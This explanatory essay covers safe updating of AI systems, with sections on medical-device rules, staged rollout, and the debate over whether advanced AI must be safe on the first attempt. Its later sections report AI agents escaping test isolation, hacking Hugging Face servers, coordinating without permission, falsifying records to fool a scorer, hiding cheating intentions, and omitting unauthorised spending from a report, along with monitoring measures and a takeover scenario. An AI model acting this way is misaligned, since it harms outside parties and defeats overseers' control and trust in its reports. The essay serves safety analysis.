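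A 10-point margin is wide for a program that finds 41% of cases. If the company compared each version only with the one before it, three updates could reduce that to about 11% without failing the comparison. The fixed minimum of 30% prevents this. The test is also too small to rule out rare errors. By the rule of three, a dangerous mistake that never occurred in 300 patients could still affect up to 1% of patients. And if the company tried many new versions on the same 300 patients, one might pass by luck.

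Few authorised AI devices have change plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports a study of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies probably selected devices differently.

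Devices that keep learning while in use are even rarer, if any exist. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, manufacturers generally lock their devices after authorisation. Even a change within an authorised plan needs controlled testing first.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. As *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains, the provider of a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". Changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment are exempt. The Act does not specify how detailed that documentation must be, and "substantial modification" has no exact equivalent in EU medical-device law, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two standards.

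Article 15 of the Act also requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This provision addresses cases like the hospital program that stopped scanning young patients, so its mistake went undiscovered.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

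The paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to sell a model that never changes, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The reform would add change plans to EU medical-device law, but only for changes that manufacturers can foresee when they apply.

Aviation has been stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. A supplier could retrain a model on the ground and submit the new version, but the guidance provides no way to approve a model that learns in flight.

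### Releasing an update in stages

Whatever the rules, engineers need to catch a bad update before it does much harm. They usually begin with regression tests, which rerun old tests to check that the new version hasn't lost an ability. Each important group needs its own pass mark, because overall accuracy can rise while accuracy for one group falls. If an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on 900 scans from large hospitals but lowers it from 90% to 80% on 100 scans from small ones, overall accuracy still rises to 90.8%.

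Next, engineers can run the new version alongside the old one on the same scans, while doctors see only the old version's answers. If the versions disagree on 3% of 10,000 scans, specialists have 300 cases to examine, and the update has put no patient at risk. This works less well for a car. A new driving program that runs without controlling the car encounters only the situations that the old program's driving leads to, so engineers cannot observe how it would recover from its own mistakes.

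The new version can then go to a small share of users. Suppose people use a system a million times a month, and an update causes serious harm once in 10,000 uses. A full release would harm about 100 people in the first month. A release to 1% of users would harm about one, with a 63% chance of at least one case that gives a warning. If the harm occurs once in a million uses, it probably won't appear during the small release. Staged release also can't prevent the first accident, so it is a poor safeguard if one accident is a catastrophe.

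*Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* recommends setting the rules for stopping or reversing a release before it happens. Otherwise, a company that has already announced an improvement may be tempted to explain away early signs of trouble.

Monitoring has to continue after full release. *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology* recommends tracking the software itself, the accuracy of its predictions and its effect on patients, including how often doctors override it. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because no single event in the decline requires a report.

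If monitoring reveals a problem, engineers can return to the old version, provided they have kept it and it still works with current equipment and data. This fixes the software but does not undo any harm the new version has done to a patient. The old version may also be out of date, for example if the update had adjusted a car's braking to allow for worn brakes.

### A learning system for ship decks

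Researchers at a US Navy aircraft centre have tried to build such checks into the learning system itself. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) designed a framework for a camera program that would automatically track activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships.

The program combines several image classifiers. Each has a reserved set of weights, which stays fixed between updates, and an active set, which keeps learning. The active set replaces the reserved set only under three conditions:

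- A human supervisor approves, unless the operators have switched off this requirement.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old weights no longer meet the standards, or they do worse than the new ones and the operators have told the system to maximise performance.

To detect unfamiliar images, the framework uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. A monitor can then alert the crew, start retraining or shut the system down.

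So far the researchers have tested the framework on small images of rotated handwritten digits, not on ships. A classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees classified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining kept the system accurate well beyond its original range when the rotation changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly.

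The live images have no labels, so the system cannot measure its own accuracy. It uses measures of confidence instead, and adds the images it labels confidently to its training data. It could therefore train itself on its own mistakes, for example by confidently labelling an upside-down 6 as a 9. Goodman and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy were correlated in their tests, but their experiments did not yet cover the parts of the framework that predict future failures and certify the system, which they left for later.

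### New knowledge in an unchanged file

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the learning from the file that a regulator or customer has approved. Developers often compress a language model by rounding each weight to one of 16 levels, which are multiplied by a scale shared across a block of weights. Suppose three neighbouring levels are 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Every value between 0.05 and 0.15 then rounds to 0.1, so a weight can move within that range without changing the rounded file.

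The method stores new knowledge in these small movements. In simplified form, the weight that the model actually uses is

stored value + room × tanh(x),

where x is what training adjusts and tanh(x) is always between −1 and 1. The room is the distance to the nearer edge of the range, minus a small safety margin. In the example it is 0.049, so if tanh(x) is 0.6, the model uses a weight of about 0.129, which still rounds to 0.1. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the original model exactly.

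Liu and colleagues prove that rounding returns the original file if every weight stays within its range, the scales stay fixed, and the computer stores the weights precisely enough. The formula keeps the weights within range no matter how long training continues.

In tests, the method taught several published models 83% to 99% of a collection of real facts. The rounding check succeeded on every weight in almost every run, including one with 24 billion weights. In each of two long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its range.

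Each update also uses up some of the room. Engineers can restore it by rounding the updated model again, but this produces a new file. In the longest test on a model with 8 billion weights, the researchers did this after every second task. After six tasks, the model had kept at least 92.8% of what it first learned on each earlier one. But it got worse at learning. Its initial score on a new task fell from 76% to 38% in one run and from 82% to 45% in another. It is still unknown whether the cycle can continue indefinitely.

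The proof applies only to the file, so it does not guarantee how the updated model will behave. Liu and colleagues say that test results for the original model do not carry over to the updated one. In one of their experiments, training went wrong and they forced every weight back into its range, which made the rounded file identical to the original. The resulting model still had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of about 2 million, while the original scored below 30. A regulator would therefore have to test each update as a new model. The method's safety benefit is that it makes updates easy to identify and reverse.

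### Retraining as part of safety engineering

Change plans work for changes that a manufacturer can foresee, but some of the most important changes follow surprises. The National Academies conclude that systems in an open world need an "outer loop", in which people and software detect something new, collect data about it, and retrain the system. Committee member Thomas Dietterich adds that the people and software must then revalidate the system (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). If a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, for example, engineers may have to change how a driverless car plans its route as well as how it recognises vehicles.

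The loop can fail at its first step. The National Academies explain that neural networks learn only the features they need for their training task. If a new object differs in other features, the network may not represent the difference, just as the CoinRun program apparently did not represent the coin. Engineers can test a detector on new objects they already know about, but they cannot check before deployment whether future surprises will resemble those objects.

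The National Academies therefore want one team to build the system and another to collect its own test data. They also want an independent body to investigate accidents and near misses, and a requirement that manufacturers upgrade systems already in use to remove the causes. Dietterich says machine learning researchers have generally cared about average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Committee chair George Pappas says safety engineers also restrict where a system operates, while machine learning researchers want models that work everywhere. A restricted system is easier to retest after each change because it faces fewer situations.

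### Who is responsible after the model changes?

Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, argues in Mint that present safety rules do not fit models that learn in use. He says that tests go out of date after release, and that rules based on a model's size or the computing power used to train it may miss small models that improve later. He cites an MIT experiment in which a model with a billion parameters solved none of the test puzzles at first, but over 70% of them after learning from training notes it had generated.

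Matthan proposes to divide responsibility as the law does for electricity, where the power company is responsible up to the meter and the household for everything beyond it. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive further learning, and their liability would then end. An organisation that used and trained the model would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for any harm even if it had been careful.

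This would give a law firm or hospital a strong reason to control what its model learns. But the comparison with electricity is imperfect, because the developer also supplies the learning method. Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a hospital could choose its data carefully and still end up with a dangerous model. Courts would then have to decide whether the developer's safeguards had been durable enough. Liability also compensates people only after they are harmed, which cannot make up for a catastrophe.

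### Slow approval and unsafe updates

A slow review can also harm people, because they have to keep using the worse version. Suppose a good update to a diagnostic program would prevent 10 serious errors a month, and a review takes six months. The delay then results in 60 errors that the update would have prevented. If the update were faulty instead, it would cause 300 errors before anyone noticed, but the review would catch it.

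Under these assumptions, skipping the review causes fewer errors on average only if fewer than one update in six is faulty. If the review took one month, that limit would be about one in 31. A faster review is therefore valuable even if most updates are good. A change plan is one way to speed up the review, because the regulator has already agreed to the tests.

But if a faulty update could cause a disaster as bad as a million ordinary errors, skipping the six-month review would be worthwhile only when fewer than about one update in 17,000 were faulty. By the rule of three, a company would need about 50,000 updates without a fault to show that its fault rate was that low.

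Change plans are therefore a reasonable compromise for a program like Fibresolve, which advises doctors and affects one patient at a time. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, regulators have good reason to require a full review of each version. They could allow more frequent updates if a separate run-time assurance mechanism that updates cannot alter reliably blocked every catastrophic action.

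## Must advanced AI be made safe on the first attempt?

When a medical program proves faulty, a regulator can withdraw it and its maker can correct it. Some researchers believe that nobody will have this chance with a sufficiently powerful AI system, because its first serious failure would kill everyone. In this dispute, the learner is the developer or society, and the few examples it can learn from are serious AI failures.

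### The argument for a single attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most kinds of mental work at least as well as people. The version on the website of MIRI, as the institute is known, contains these steps:

1. Developers cannot make a deadly system safe by letting it kill people and then correcting it. They have to develop their safety methods on systems too weak to cause a final disaster.
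2. A much more capable system has options that weaker ones lacked, such as deceiving its operators or escaping their control. Some problems will therefore appear in it for the first time, and others will return after developers thought they had fixed them.
3. The safety methods must therefore work in conditions where nobody has been able to test them.
4. If they fail, everyone dies, so nobody can use what the failure revealed to try again.

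Yudkowsky doesn't think developers can avoid the problem by building only weak systems, because he expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to too.

He would accept a powerful and useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also thinks people could solve the problem in a hundred years with unlimited retries, so most of the danger comes from having only one attempt.

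In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but they can't bring it back for repairs, and some probes have failed because of faults that the ground tests missed. Even then, the engineers could build a better probe afterwards.

### What can weaker systems teach?

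In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano agrees that developers have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but he thinks they can learn a great deal before it. They can create small versions of the expected failures and test which remedies work, as in other fields of research.

Christiano thinks the lack of a second attempt makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists. Weaker systems can reveal a problem without forcing anyone to solve it, so a company can build a more powerful system anyway.

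Yudkowsky also accepts that weaker systems provide useful information. But he thinks this information will be enough only if developers foresee every deadly problem, produce it early in a laboratory, and find a solution that still works in the stronger system. Suppose there are 20 such problems, and developers have an independent 90% chance of dealing with each one. Their chance of dealing with all 20 is 12%. If the chance for each problem is 99%, their chance of dealing with all 20 is 82%.

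The main disagreement is therefore about how many lessons from the last system that cannot cause an irreversible disaster will apply to the first one that can. In a 2025 review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that its argument depends on a sudden jump in ability. If each model is only slightly stronger than the one before, it will probably have most of the same faults, and developers can correct their methods as they go.

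Gradual progress helps, but one model will still be the first that could defeat human attempts to stop it. If earlier models behaved well only because they predicted that resistance would fail, behaviour could change abruptly at that point even though ability had grown smoothly. Developers would get a warning only if a weaker model resisted too early or if they detected its intention to resist later.

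A warning is also of little use if developers can't fix the underlying problem, and training a model to stop showing the warning sign can hide the problem instead. In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a model wrote plans to cheat while working on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised it for writing these plans, it often continued to cheat but stopped mentioning that it intended to.

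### Low stakes and high stakes

Christiano distinguishes two settings in which AI has to be made safe. In a low-stakes setting, any small number of decisions matters little, so developers have time to notice bad behaviour and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do irreparable harm before anyone reacts.

In *Low vs high stakes alignment*, the blogger awestover describes a model that developers keep retraining on new data, with a delay of one to three months. The stakes are the most harm any single action could do, assuming the model behaves well afterwards.

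Suppose a company's AI assistant handles 100,000 refund requests a day, a new fault affects one request in 1,000, and each mistake costs at most $100. If the developers take 30 days to correct the fault, it affects about 3,000 requests and costs at most $300,000. The company can pay this and learn from the fault. But if any one of those mistakes could destroy the company, the company would be very unlikely to survive the month.

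Low-stakes alignment is still difficult because developers have to recognise bad decisions when they see them, but they do not have to prevent every one in advance. For high-stakes decisions, they also need safeguards such as a search for failures before deployment or a separate mechanism that blocks dangerous actions.

The stakes depend on what the system can do as well as on its task. They would be high for the refund assistant if it could also change the company's bank details. Yudkowsky argues that a system much more intelligent than people would probably be dangerous even if it could only produce text for people to read. If he is right, developers cannot keep the stakes low for such a system by limiting its access. They can do so for weaker systems, provided the limits hold.

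### Disasters that almost happened

Other organisations have to learn from disasters they must not repeat. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways to do this. An organisation can examine one event in great detail, using observers with different interests and interpretations. It can also study events that almost happened, including near misses and imagined histories in which small changes lead to a different outcome.

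Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than disasters. Suppose an airline has ten dangerous events a year, and one in 100 ends in a crash while the rest are near misses. It would have about one crash every ten years. If a new procedure halved the number of dangerous events, the airline might see the improvement in its near misses within two or three years, but would need decades to see it in its crashes.

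A crash in 1974 taught people in aviation the value of sharing reports of near misses. A TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

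In 1976, the United States started the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA runs it, so people do not have to report their mistakes directly to the regulator that could punish them. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

But near misses can also make people too confident. Pieces of foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. In 2003, foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, and all seven astronauts died. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged a manager whose space mission escaped failure by luck much as they judged one whose mission succeeded.

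March and colleagues recognised that near misses are ambiguous. When a pilot avoids a collision, it shows both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. How much reassurance is justified depends on the number of such incidents. Suppose an organisation thinks it equally likely that one in ten or one in 1,000 of its dangerous incidents will end in disaster. After surviving one incident, it should still give the one-in-ten rate a probability of 47%. After surviving ten, it should give that rate a probability of 26%.

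This calculation assumes that the danger stays the same. The next aircraft usually resembles the last one, but the next AI model may be more capable, so a failure that was a near miss with the last model could be a disaster with the new one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they could find and use security flaws. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, was supposed to be isolated from the other agents and the internet.

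Some of the 898 tasks were apparently impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had created without permission. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. It also reports that agents had found a way to work out the answers to all the tasks within four hours, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained each answer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring program, so the attack could not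 have improved their scores.

Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused, and one described the break-in as "clearly unethical".

In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with security tests. The damage was limited, but OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent it.

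| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July failure did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | Agents made an internal service crash, and staff found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, restricted access and resumed testing on 7 July |
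| 8 July | Agents had a new message board and had reached the internet again | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, after the attack |

### What changed, and what followed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training of new models. It also isolated its tests more strictly and restricted their internet access.

OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It requires a monitoring program to check the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

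OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security in August, according to one source in a Reuters investigation relayed by Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. Reuters' sources also said that employees had previously reported security weaknesses to executives and the board.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that another agent escaped after these changes. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the agent allegedly left its isolated environment during training on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that is correct and the alert counted as severe, detection had improved greatly since July,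 but the 30-minute rule had failed.

In October, Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quoted a Reuters report that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Later that month, Ofonagoro's *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (2026) described a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report.

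California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested these claims, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. The total also does not show whether OpenAI's changes worked, because some of the incidents happened before them. To compare the risk before and after the changes, investigators would need the dates and severity of the incidents and the number of agents OpenAI ran in each period.

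OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. According to Inc. Russia, the company says that all major developers face similar risks and that the lawsuit singles it out for an industry-wide problem.

### Who investigates?

The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of airlines and manufacturers, normally investigates aircraft accidents in the United States. METR and Redwood had much less power when they investigated an incident involving OpenAI. Their three investigators spent six days at the company, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not check OpenAI's account of the incident.

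METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it, and that the company was very forthcoming. But METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about wording and redactions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that OpenAI should give investigators the kind of access the NTSB gets, or that the law should require it after serious incidents.

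METR has since called for investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that these would examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably stop it. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

OpenAI has begun a trial programme that gives METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material. This is more access than outsiders had before, but OpenAI could still use these limits to keep investigators from seeing the most important failure.

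### Two readings of the incident

The incident supports Christiano's claim that developers can learn from weaker systems. It revealed that agents could cooperate without permission, persist with impossible tasks and try to falsify records, and it did so while people could still stop them. The agents also left a readable record of their reasoning, so investigators could study why they acted this way.

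Some useful safeguards already existed. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. If so, OpenAI's main failure was not using its safeguards or acting on the warnings, which fits Christiano's view that the institutional problem is the harder one.

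But OpenAI improved its monitoring with knowledge of this incident, so a good result on the same incident is weak evidence that the monitoring would detect a different one. The jailbreak filters described earlier also worked best against attacks similar to those they had already encountered.

In early July, OpenAI blocked the agents' access and cleared their message board, but within three days the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. Yudkowsky's supporters can point to this failed repair, which matches his warning that a problem may return after a first fix. It happened with agents that he would consider far too weak to be the final test.

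The agents also made little effort to hide from people. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but these were small, and the agents meant them to fool the automatic scorer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks later systems may hide much better, and writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that this incident may be the last such clear warning before it is too late.

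Cotra says the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She thinks agents will probably be able to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company within another six months. They might then gradually take control of the company's security and of the models it builds next. This is her personal judgment, and the takeover she describes would require several further steps. One reader replied that most ways of taking over the world would probably not be available within six months.

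The incident does not show whether safety lessons will carry over to a system that could cause an irreversible disaster. Better evidence would come from failures that developers did not use in designing their safeguards. For example, OpenAI could keep its current monitor unchanged and test it on new kinds of misbehaviour in each stronger model. Christiano's view would become more plausible if the monitor kept detecting them, and Yudkowsky's would if it caught only repeats of the July incident or if stronger models learned to evade it. But even a long run of good results would come only from systems that people had been able to stop.
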